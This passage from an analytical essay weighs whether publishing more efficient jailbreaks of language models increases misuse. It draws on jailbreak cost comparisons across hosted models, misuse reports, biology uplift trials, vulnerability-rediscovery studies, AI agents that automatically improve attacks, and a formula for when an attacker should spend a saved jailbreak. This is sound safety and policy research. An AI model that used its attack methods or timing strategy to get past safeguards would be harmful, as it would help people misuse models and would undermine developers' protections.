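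The attacker with the highest score ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. This attacker used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts did, and relied on security-testing tools that anyone can download. The attacker stood out because the software built around Claude let the model carry out one stage after another without a person directing each step, and a more efficient jailbreak would not have supplied that software.

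Guru and colleagues sorted the accounts by what people asked Claude to do, so their categories don't show whether those people got past its safeguards with a public jailbreak, an improved one or one of their own. Some may not have needed a jailbreak. An article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that ordinary conversation is often enough to get dangerous answers, and cites tests that the security company Alice ran in February 2026.

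Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram and its offshoot ISWAP in Nigeria. ADF Magazine reports that they had bypassed some safeguards and used AI to plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosive devices. According to The Decoder, both factions had their own AI units, which gave lessons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that this training covered jailbreaking. In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich urges developers to test their models against trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back.

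A packaged jailbreak saves a group like this less effort than it would save someone working alone, because the group's members share methods. The group would still benefit from a published replacement when a developer blocks its method. The interviews, which took place in 2025 and 2026 according to the Washington Examiner, are limited evidence about current models. They included commanders and specialists who were last involved in 2024, when safeguards were weaker, and former fighters' memories are hard to check against any log.

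Offenders can also buy the results of a jailbreak without performing one. A misuse report by Anthropic (2025) describes someone who sold AI-generated ransomware as a service, and the buyers may never have used the model. One person who gets past the safeguards can supply many new attackers in this way, but saving a few hundred dollars on the jailbreak would matter little to a seller with many customers.

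Evidence of a trade in jailbreaks themselves is thinner. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company pays outside firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and for access keys stolen from customers whose accounts have fewer restrictions. Anthropic thinks a purchase is unlikely to lead to a chemical or biological weapon. The seller would have to find a powerful jailbreak well before anyone else and keep it from everyone who might report it, and the buyer would run an extra risk of detection. Anthropic was also offering up to $26,000 for reports of such jailbreaks, so sellers had a legal way to profit from them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more worried about a black market, because many developers offer no comparable way to report a jailbreak.

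More recent cases suggest that offenders are using AI to commit existing kinds of crime more cheaply. In September 2026 Anthropic published another report on misuse, covering cyberattacks, surveillance, scams and weapons work between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* introduces the cyber cases with "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, appeared in only one case, in which Claude's answers were used to train another model. Their stronger safeguards may have driven offenders elsewhere, but Fable 5 only came out in June, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it catches.

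### Hosted models with strong and weak safeguards

Whether the jailbreak is the main obstacle to misuse depends heavily on the model. The table compares four developers on the July 2026 tests by Timm and colleagues, which used random and expert-chosen combinations of techniques. The costs are for random search.

| Developer and model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
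|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound. If a universal jailbreak for either model exists among these combinations, finding it would probably cost an attacker more than that. The previous flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI also withstood every combination, so the age of the models does not explain the gap between developers.

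The safeguards on the two strong models are hard to get past, but not impossible. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because these would have cost too much to run at that scale. UK AISI has broken every model it has tested and built a fully automated method that finds universal jailbreaks for the strongest defences in use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

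Isolated harmful answers are easier to get. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attacking model working without human help got 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,315 from the older Opus 4.8, each confirmed by at least four of five judge models. On both models, a TAP-style search succeeded in about 10% of the attempts that got any reply. One answer might be enough for a scam, but a long technical project needs many.

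Anthropic's safeguards report covers attackers with basic scientific training who need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version of its classifiers on the first of eight questions. Four of them got past it on all eight, which took about 50 hours on average and at least 33. Even after seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours. Each further use therefore still took hours of work after the attacker had found a method. An improvement that automated this work could let in people who lack the skill or patience for it, and would also save time for those who have both.

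Anthropic regards a publicly known universal jailbreak as the most important route to this kind of misuse. It thinks attackers are unlikely to find their own before someone else reports it, and expects effective public ones to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic made these judgements in May 2025, while arguing that its own safeguards were sufficient. If they are right, publication matters most for well-defended models, because most attackers have no other way to get past the safeguards.

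Anthropic was also somewhat reassured by the poor quality of jailbroken answers, which often left out details that an unrestricted model would give. This is less reassuring now. Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced attackers, as evidence that the loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

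Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, are weakly defended. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for Grok in the cyber field alone costs $24 to find, and says that anyone could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes of searching. Lowering the cost further would hardly matter to an attacker who can already use these techniques. However, the estimates assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit, which combines the techniques and tests the results automatically. A beginner without a toolkit has to do both by hand, so publishing an easy one could bring in new attackers even on a weakly defended model.

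Poorly protected models also limit how much misuse the well-protected ones can prevent. FAR.AI expects attackers to try several other models when one refuses them, so the cost that matters is that of the cheapest jailbreak on a model that can do the task. Suppose a new paper cuts the cost of a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 from $14,000 to $7,000. Someone who can do the same job with Grok 4.5 for $58 gains nothing from it. The paper adds risk only for tasks that Fable 5 can do and Grok 4.5 cannot, which may include some of the most dangerous ones.

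### Open-weight models

Open-weight models that no longer refuse are so easy to obtain that safety researchers use them as tools. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write candidate harmful requests for their tests and produce sample answers for use in grading. They then had three other open-weight models rate the requests, because hosted models often refused.

Safeguards therefore rarely stop someone who has such a model. The attacker may lack the hardware to run it, or the model may be unable to do what the attacker wants. A more efficient jailbreak helps with neither problem. A lone beginner might still prefer a simple prompt to installing a model at home, but beginners can also buy online access to open-weight models from several companies or use a weakly defended hosted model.

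The exception is a new model whose refusals nobody has removed yet. This is unlikely to last long, because anyone with the skill to adapt a known method can share the result with everyone.

### Tasks whose difficulty lies outside the model

For some harms, an attacker still has to do most of the work, even with a model that has no safeguards. In an extreme example, a former ISWAP commander told Juelich that the group had used AI to work out how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around military bases, copying a scene from a film. According to The Decoder, eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

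The evidence from biology is more systematic. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could outperform 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), but it was unclear whether this would help a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so these participants already had much of what a jailbreak would have given them.

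Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of the intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

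Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is evidence against a very large benefit from these models, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows hand skills better than text does. More queries at a lower price would not have solved these problems. Real offenders would also have to obtain the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, which the researchers supplied in the trial. But offenders might have more than eight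 weeks, or more experience at the start.

On tasks done entirely at a computer, AI helped much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Of those with AI, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The sample was small (57 people), and some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts.

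Getting past safeguards was not the main obstacle in either trial, because Hong and colleagues had switched off the classifiers and most of Zhang's participants had little trouble with the safeguards. That may not be true of the best-defended models of late 2026. Both trials used models from 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are now well over a year old. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. If so, someone who jailbreaks a newer model faces fewer other obstacles, and the jailbreak is more useful than it was in 2025.

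A large improvement in laboratory success might not raise the danger by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered what it would mean if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Someone would still need to want an outbreak, get hold of the materials and avoid being caught.

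Cyberattacks and many kinds of fraud have fewer physical obstacles because most of the work takes place on a computer. An improved jailbreak could therefore increase misuse more there, especially by people who already have victims in mind and a way to take their money. Beginners would find it harder because they have to acquire both.

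## Would withholding the improvement keep it from attackers?

Researchers who publish a better version of a public attack often argue that holding it back would achieve nothing. *Claudini* (2026), a paper on AI agents that improve attacks, concludes that keeping such methods quiet "only helps the attackers who would find them anyway". Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Someone else will soon find the same improvement, or one just as good.
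2. Attackers are among the people who will find it.
3. Withholding it therefore delays attackers only briefly.

The length of that delay is the "months brought forward" in the earlier risk calculation. Nobody has measured how often attackers improve jailbreaks on their own. The best evidence on how often separate people find the same thing comes from software vulnerabilities.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

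Two studies from 2017 were meant to inform the debate over whether the US government should report the vulnerabilities it knows about or keep them for its own use. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits that a private research group had collected over 14 years for vulnerabilities with no public fix, and checked how many of these vulnerabilities later became public. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the group's remaining stock in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90-day period. About 40% of the vulnerabilities became public over the 14 years, including eight that the group disclosed itself.

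*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead counted how often two parties reported the same serious flaw to the software's maker. Of its 2,679 records, 12.7% had at least one duplicate report.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Share reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report.

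The estimates differ mainly because the studies covered different kinds of searchers. The private group wanted flaws it could use in operations, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws from public bug hunters and use different techniques. Reading code by hand, for instance, often turns up different problems from automated testing. The people in the other study were mostly looking for anything a software maker would fix, often with the same tools as one another, which made them more likely to find the same flaws.

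Both figures have known biases. Herr and colleagues probably missed some duplicates, because they could count them only until a patch came out and few people report a flaw after that. On the other hand, when a well-known researcher reports several flaws in one program, other bug hunters start looking there, so their finds are not fully independent.

The private group's figure has attracted more criticism. The blogger hboeck objects that calculating how much of the group's stock outsiders had found would require knowing what every other group held in secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, puts the average shelf life of an exploit at about one year, while Ablon and Bogart estimate 6.9 years.

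The 5.76% also fits poorly with the same study's lifetime estimate. That estimate assumes a constant risk of discovery, so an average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13% of exploits die each year, close to the 12.7% in the other study. Much of the gap between 5.76% and 13% probably arises because the lifetime estimate leaves out 80 of the exploits, many of them for flaws that had disappeared in a rewrite of the program or whose status was uncertain.

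Even at the highest of these rates, for Android, almost four in five flaws had only one known finder. So in 2017 it was wrong to assume that someone else would soon find a given software vulnerability.

### Are improvements easier to find than new flaws?

People will probably find an improvement sooner, because the original attack is public and everyone knows where to start. People also seem to rediscover minor discoveries more often than major ones. Figures that the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues show a rediscovery rate of 16.9% for the most severe flaws, but 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels of severity.

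An attacker could also use a different improvement. Unlike rediscovering a vulnerability, which requires finding that particular flaw, making a jailbreak more efficient can be done with any equally efficient method. *Claudini* counts more than 30 published descendants of GCG, the automated search from 2023. If one research group had withheld its version, attackers could have used another group's.

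But an improvement that is easy to find can still go unfound for years. When *Claudini* used a standard program to adjust the settings of 25 published attacks, the best result had less than half the error of the strongest attack in its original form. (Error measures how far the target model is from producing the text the attacker wants.) Anyone could have done this earlier. Academic researchers gain more from a new method than from tuning an old one, and the work-averse criminals in the software studies seldom improved an exploit that still made money. So how soon someone finds an improvement depends both on how hard it is to find and on whether anyone has a reason to look.

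### AI makes independent discovery faster

AI tools have made it much easier to look for bugs, and maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, now see different people finding the same ones. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for the kernel, the core of the system. In the two years to spring 2026, the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, some reports described a bug that somebody else had also found, which Tarreau calls "something that never happened before". Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) says that different groups report the same bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

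*Documentation* (Tarreau, May 2026) proposed a rule that anyone who finds a kernel bug with the help of AI must treat it as public, on the grounds that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that the maintainers of three widely used programs for internet addresses have reached a similar view. These are reports from overworked maintainers, not measured rates, and the Linux kernel attracts far more attention than most software. Still, daily duplicates are hard to reconcile with the rates from 2017.

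As an exception to the rule, the Linux kernel documentation says finders should not publicly share a reproducer (code that triggers the bug) because it could cause harm. The maintainers thus assume that others know about the flaw but still see some value in withholding the code.

### AI agents that improve published attacks

*Claudini* tests whether AI can improve jailbreaks. The researchers gave AI agents a library of 33 published attacks with their results, a program for scoring new ones and a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote a new version, tested it, studied the result and tried again, up to about 100 times.

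One target was an open-weight filter from OpenAI that decides whether a message is safe. On 40 requests about weapons of mass destruction that the agents had not seen, the best published attack got past the filter 48% of the time, while the agents' best attack got past it 80% of the time. A separate run reached 75% with a very different design. Other attacks that the agents had developed on unrelated models succeeded every time against a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to resist hidden instructions. The best tuned version of a published attack succeeded against the same model 82% of the time.

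The agents mostly combined parts of existing attacks and adjusted the settings, so most of their results are efficiency improvements. Two of the agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same idea. Kimi is an open-weight model, so an attacker could run the same kind of search and no developer could stop it. However, like GCG, the resulting attacks run directly only on open-weight models.

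This supports the claim that others would find such improvements, but the agents could find them quickly because other researchers had published the work they built on. When the Claude agent had only GCG and an internet connection instead of the full library, its best attack had about 18 times as much error. An author deciding whether to publish one paper can take that earlier work as given, but a rule for the whole field would affect how much of it there is.

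In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who heads the company's simulated attacks, argues that models learn from every public post about a new technique and then help unskilled people use it. Fussell says beginners used to need time to read, set up a laboratory and fix their mistakes, and defenders could use this delay. Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into private groups as a result.

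The argument is plausible, but Fussell offers no data for it. The Claude and GPT agents in *Claudini* had presumably been trained on some of the published attacks and could search for the rest online, but they still did much worse without the library. An organised collection of working code seems to help an AI system more than its training does. An agent can also read a paper on the day it appears, so it can use a published attack before any model has been trained on it.

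### How much does withholding the code protect?

Jailbreak Foundry, which turns papers into attack code, gives the best measure of what an attacker can recover from a paper. Across 30 attacks, the rebuilt versions scored an average of 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Sixteen matched or beat the originals and 14 did worse, with differences ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. Half of the attacks took 25 minutes or less to rebuild, and 82% of runs finished within an hour.

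The system rebuilt eight attacks from the paper alone, and their success rates were on average about 4.5 percentage points lower than the published ones, which would make little difference to most attackers.

Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks both with and without the original code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. The code added about five percentage points for two simple attacks, but 48.6 for one with many supporting components. The researchers chose some of the five because those attacks had shown unusually large gains, so the 20-point average probably overstates how much code helps with a typical attack. They found that the code helped mainly by supplying small implementation details that the papers had left out.

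Withholding the code of a simple attack protects less than it used to, because someone with a similar system can rebuild it in about half an hour. Releasing the code also adds less, since it saves that person only the half-hour. An author who argues from this that withholding is useless must also accept that release is less useful, at least for people who have such a system.

Code still matters for complicated attacks, and for people who would never set up a system to read papers for them. Many of the criminals in Litvak's study copied public code with little idea of how it worked. They may use an attack only if they can get a finished tool, even if a more capable person could easily have built one.

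Fang and colleagues warn that their system may lower the barrier to misuse by making known attacks easier to reproduce and run at scale. The warning should be taken seriously because the system makes the attacks in dozens of papers easier to run, whereas a code release does this for only one. Once attackers have such a system, it matters less whether an author releases the code for a single attack and more how much detail the paper gives.

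### Are attackers among the finders?

Evidence that researchers often make the same discoveries does not show that criminals make them too. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about Ablon and Bogart's study of the private group's exploits. Ablon and Bogart measured how often vulnerabilities became public, but critics of government secrecy want to know how often hostile groups rediscover them in secret.

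One small clue comes from hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2016 and 2017. Herr and colleagues note that of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, only one had already appeared in someone else's attacks and been patched. They warn against reading much into this 20% rate, because nobody outside the NSA knows how the five compare with the rest of its vulnerabilities.

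For jailbreaks, whether withholding an improvement keeps it from attackers probably depends on their skill and resources. A government-backed group can employ people or run AI agents to improve attacks. Most of the other attackers described so far copy or buy the jailbreaks they use.

Withholding an improvement therefore delays some attackers much longer than others. A capable group might need perhaps a few days of computing to find it independently, while someone who relies on finished tools has to wait until another person builds and shares one. AI agents should shorten the delay for less capable attackers as they become easier to use, but an attacker still has to think of using them, and running hundreds of experiments requires some money and graphics processors.

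### Leaks of restricted tools

An author might give the improvement only to vetted researchers, but restricted tools can leak. The best-known example in software security is Cobalt Strike, whose seller screens customers. Criminals have still long used cracked copies with the licence checks disabled. IBM's Fussell writes that cracked versions of attack tools "have always followed the genuine releases".

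A leak can do more damage than rediscovery because attackers get a finished tool instead of having to build one. The NSA leak included the vulnerability that made the WannaCry worm possible.

However, these cases don't show that leaks are inevitable. Cobalt Strike went to many paying customers, and any copy could leak. The NSA was an obvious target for theft. When Ablon and Bogart asked several exploit developers how their exploits had stopped being secret, they mostly blamed routine changes to the software and, less often, independent discovery by someone checking the code. None blamed a leak or a customer's use of the exploit, although they rarely knew how customers used their exploits.

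Whether a withheld improvement leaks probably depends most on how many copies exist. An improvement kept on three co-authors' computers is much less likely to leak than a tool sent to hundreds of testing firms. Even if a tool eventually leaks, restricting it may have kept it from criminals for a year or two, and that delay is a benefit. Cobalt Strike's spread among criminals shows that restricting it eventually failed, but not how long the restriction worked or how many people it kept out.

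### Jailbreaks that attackers keep secret

Sometimes an attacker already has the improvement when a researcher considers publishing it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, gives a simplified account of how such an attacker should decide when to use a jailbreak. Using it now risks exposing it. Waiting gives developers time to block it, but if it still works later, the attacker can use it on a more capable AI model.

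The model has three quantities:

- Δ is the number of months the attacker waits.
- h is the jailbreak's half-life, the time in which its chance of still working falls by half.
- τ is the time in which the capability of AI models doubles.

The essay assumes that misuse becomes more valuable by the same amount with each doubling of capability. A jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Compared with immediate use, the expected value of waiting is then:

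U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is worth if it does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The essay takes 4.3 months for τ, from METR's measurements of how fast the length of task that AI can complete is growing. The results for several half-lives are:

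| Half-life | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | under a day | 99% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

An attacker should therefore save any jailbreak with a half-life of more than about three months. If attackers do this, the attacks developers see today are weaker than the ones attackers have saved, and safeguards look stronger than they are.

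Suppose an attacker is holding a jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months when a researcher publishes the same method. The developer starts working on a fix, and the half-life drops to two months. The formula now gives a negative wait, so the attacker does best by using the jailbreak immediately. Publication has roughly halved the jailbreak's expected value to the attacker, from 1.9 to 1.0, or reduced it to nothing if the developer blocks it first. But it has also moved the misuse forward by 13 months and given the method to everyone who didn't have it.

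Whether publication reduces harm depends on who held the improvement secretly and how many others can use it. If one well-funded group was saving the jailbreak for a much more capable model, spoiling that plan could be worth a burst of minor misuse now. If no attacker had it, there is no such plan to spoil, and publication only spreads the method. The claim that attackers already have the improvement is therefore a stronger argument for publication than the claim that they would find it soon, but an author can seldom check whether they have it.

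The model's result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the value of misuse doubled with each doubling of capability, instead of growing by a fixed amount, an attacker should wait forever when h is greater than τ and not at all when h is smaller. The model also leaves out the preference for money now over money later, which would shorten the wait. Nobody has measured the half-life of secret jailbreaks. The essay cites the median of about five years that Ablon and Bogart found for software exploits, but Anthropic blocked the technique that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 within weeks of learning of it.

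Efficiency improvements probably stay useful for less time than newly found weaknesses, because fully fixing the weakness behind the original attack stops them too. Other people working on the same public method may find the improvement too. Attackers therefore have less reason to save one for later, and publishing it is less likely to expose a valuable secret.

On an open-weight model, an attacker who knew the jailbreak before it was published can keep using it, and everyone who reads the paper can use it too.

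## What do defenders gain when the improvement is published?

Any harm that a publication helps defenders prevent should be subtracted from its marginal risk. People in software security have long disagreed about how much harm defenders prevent because of published offensive security tools, which are programs that carry out known attacks. Researchers often release these tools free to everyone.

### The argument over free attack tools

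In 2019 Andrew Thompson of the security company FireEye wrote that releasing offensive security tools without restriction has "no viable justification". *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019) is one of the replies that disagreed.

*Adding to the Dialogue*, a blog post in Thompson's defence, makes perhaps the best case for the critics. It accepts that criminals would build their own tools if they couldn't get free ones, but argues that this would leave them less time and money for attacks. The post also questions how many defenders benefit. A good security team can study a free tool and learn to recognise it, but in the author's experience most companies can barely manage basic security. The author has no figures for this and suggests a survey.

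Supporters of publication reply that defenders need to see an attack work. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* says that a successful hack disproves a company's claim that its product is secure. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019), which outlines the arguments on both sides, adds that testers without realistic tools would leave their clients unprepared for real intrusions, and that people with little money learn security testing from free code. It also claims that defences against whole classes of attack tend to appear only after someone shares a working version. Its example is Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from Windows computers, which led to a Windows defence called Credential Guard.

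That defence came "eventually", according to the outline. Fussell writes in the article for IBM that government-backed attackers began using Mimikatz almost as soon as it came out. Mimikatz also exposed a weakness in how Windows handled passwords, so it is weaker evidence for publishing refinements of an attack that defenders already know. Fussell still thinks sharing among professionals has usually done more good than harm, but expects AI to upset that balance.

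Litvak's map supplied some data on how criminals use free tools, but he told The Daily Swig in 2020 that there was still no hard evidence of the benefits. He was especially doubtful about full-featured programs for controlling other people's computers, because they give an intruder everything needed for the next break-in.

### When disclosure favours defence

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers have borrowed their case for openness from computer security without checking whether it fits. In their account, defenders gain most from a publication under these conditions:

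- They did not already have the knowledge and would not soon have found it.
- They can understand and apply it.
- Enough people will work on a solution.
- An effective solution exists.
- The solution can spread cheaply.

Software bugs often meet the last two conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. By contrast, a 2003 paper on locks showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole lock system.

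Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly worried about people using AI to deceive others. Criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone to make a company send them money. That fraud works because people recognise one another by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

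Jailbreaks exploit a weakness in the model itself, so the argument about social habits does not apply directly. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" or whether a superficial change could remove it. The weakness behind jailbreaks seems fairly deep. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, but a model's refusals come from training that adjusts billions of parameters together, so training against one attack may leave similar ones working. A filter in front of the model can block a particular attack without removing the underlying weakness.

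Efficiency improvements are especially unlikely to meet the first condition. Publication is valuable partly because it alerts defenders to a problem, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that this is redundant if defenders already know of the problem, and here they know of it from the original attack. The large companies that run hosted models also employ many researchers who could find the improvement themselves.

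Since 2020, hosted models have come to meet the last condition better than most software does, because the developer can change a filter for every user at once. But a developer who can add a filter within days may still be unable to keep it if it annoys too many customers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocks by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits.

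For open-weight models, Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism still holds, because defenders can apply what they learn from an attack only to the next model. Learning even that much is hard. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) found that tests of tamper-resistant safeguards can easily make the safeguards look more durable than they are.

### Stronger attacks as tests of defences

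Researchers often justify attack papers as a way to measure how well safeguards hold. Javier Rando questions this in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*. He compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which researchers competed for higher scores on the same test. Rando argues that the field learns little from a slightly higher success rate against models that everyone knows to be vulnerable. He also notes that researchers still test models with the original GCG, the automated search from 2023, instead of its marginally improved successors. If evaluators ignore the improvements, defenders get no better measurements from them.

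Rando would still welcome a paper that breaks a defence whose developers call it robust, or one that studies a new kind of system, such as AI agents, but not a small change that gets an old attack past a patch. In a longer version of the essay, Rando responds to colleagues who argue that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge. Rando largely agrees, but would prefer newcomers to work on more promising problems.

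The continued use of the original GCG can also support the opposite conclusion, that the field needs stronger tests and isn't using them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) notes that the latest models defend better against the strings GCG produces. A good result against the original may therefore show only that the developer prepared for that attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading weak tests can be. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection (instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads). The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most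 of them. One defence that had allowed 2% of a fixed set of attacks allowed 96% of the adapted ones. More than 90% of attacks also succeeded against Google's Model Armor, a commercial filter, so the false confidence was not confined to academic prototypes.

Nasr and colleagues blame the weak tests partly on the amount of computation that strong attacks need. GCG sends the target 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short string, so researchers who want to test a defence reuse old prompts or stop the search early. This is probably the best argument for publishing efficiency improvements, because researchers have no excuse for a weak test when a strong attack takes little computation. Nasr and colleagues published their methods as well as their results, and argue that withholding them would have been more dangerous because people would deploy defences that only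 appear to work.

The experiment supports that argument only in part. Nasr and colleagues deliberately used existing attack ideas and plenty of computing power. Earlier evaluations had mostly lacked effort and adaptation to the particular defence, and a faster general-purpose attack would supply neither. People were also better than programs at breaking the defences. In a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public contest together succeeded every time.

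Their paper would pass Rando's test, because it broke defences that others had called robust. By that test, an improvement's value to evaluators depends on its target. Raising an attack's success rate by ten percentage points against a model that already fails half the time would change nobody's mind, but an efficient attack that defeats a trusted filter might. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) is a more recent example of why the choice of attack matters, since defences that helped against simple attacks on open-source models worked less well against long, complex attacks.

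A better attack also can't make up for a judge that scores attacks inaccurately. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), even the ranking of the seven tested models depended on how the researchers measured success.

### Training data for safeguards

Developers can use published attacks as training examples for a model or a filter. An improved attack is useful for this only if the model or filter learns something from it that it would not learn from the original.

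Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how well a filter generalises from very few examples. They took one successful example of each of six known attack strategies, had a language model write 1,000 similar attacks for each strategy, and retrained the filter on these and harmless requests. Attack success fell by an average of 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for variants the filter had not seen. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

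The unseen variants simulated how attackers respond when a developer blocks an attack, so they resemble efficiency improvements. Suppose a variant succeeded half the time before filtering. At the average rates, it would succeed about 3% of the time against a filter trained only on the original attack, and about 0.2% against one trained on the variant. Most of the protection would then come from training on the original attack, which is already public.

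That estimate may overstate how well the filter works, because Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, whereas an attacker would keep adjusting until something worked. When Nasr and colleagues did this against four filters, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% of the time against the fourth. An improvement that gets past an updated filter would show the developer a real gap. But the developer needs only an example to close that gap, and can get one from a private report or its own logs. Publication adds most when it reaches other developers whose filters have the same gap.

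Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, propose ranking attacks by how much they improve a defence. Their method, called A-MESS, starts from a score v(S), which measures how well a defence performs when its developer builds it with a set of attacks S. An attack's contribution is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

contribution of attack a = average of [v(S with a) − v(S)]

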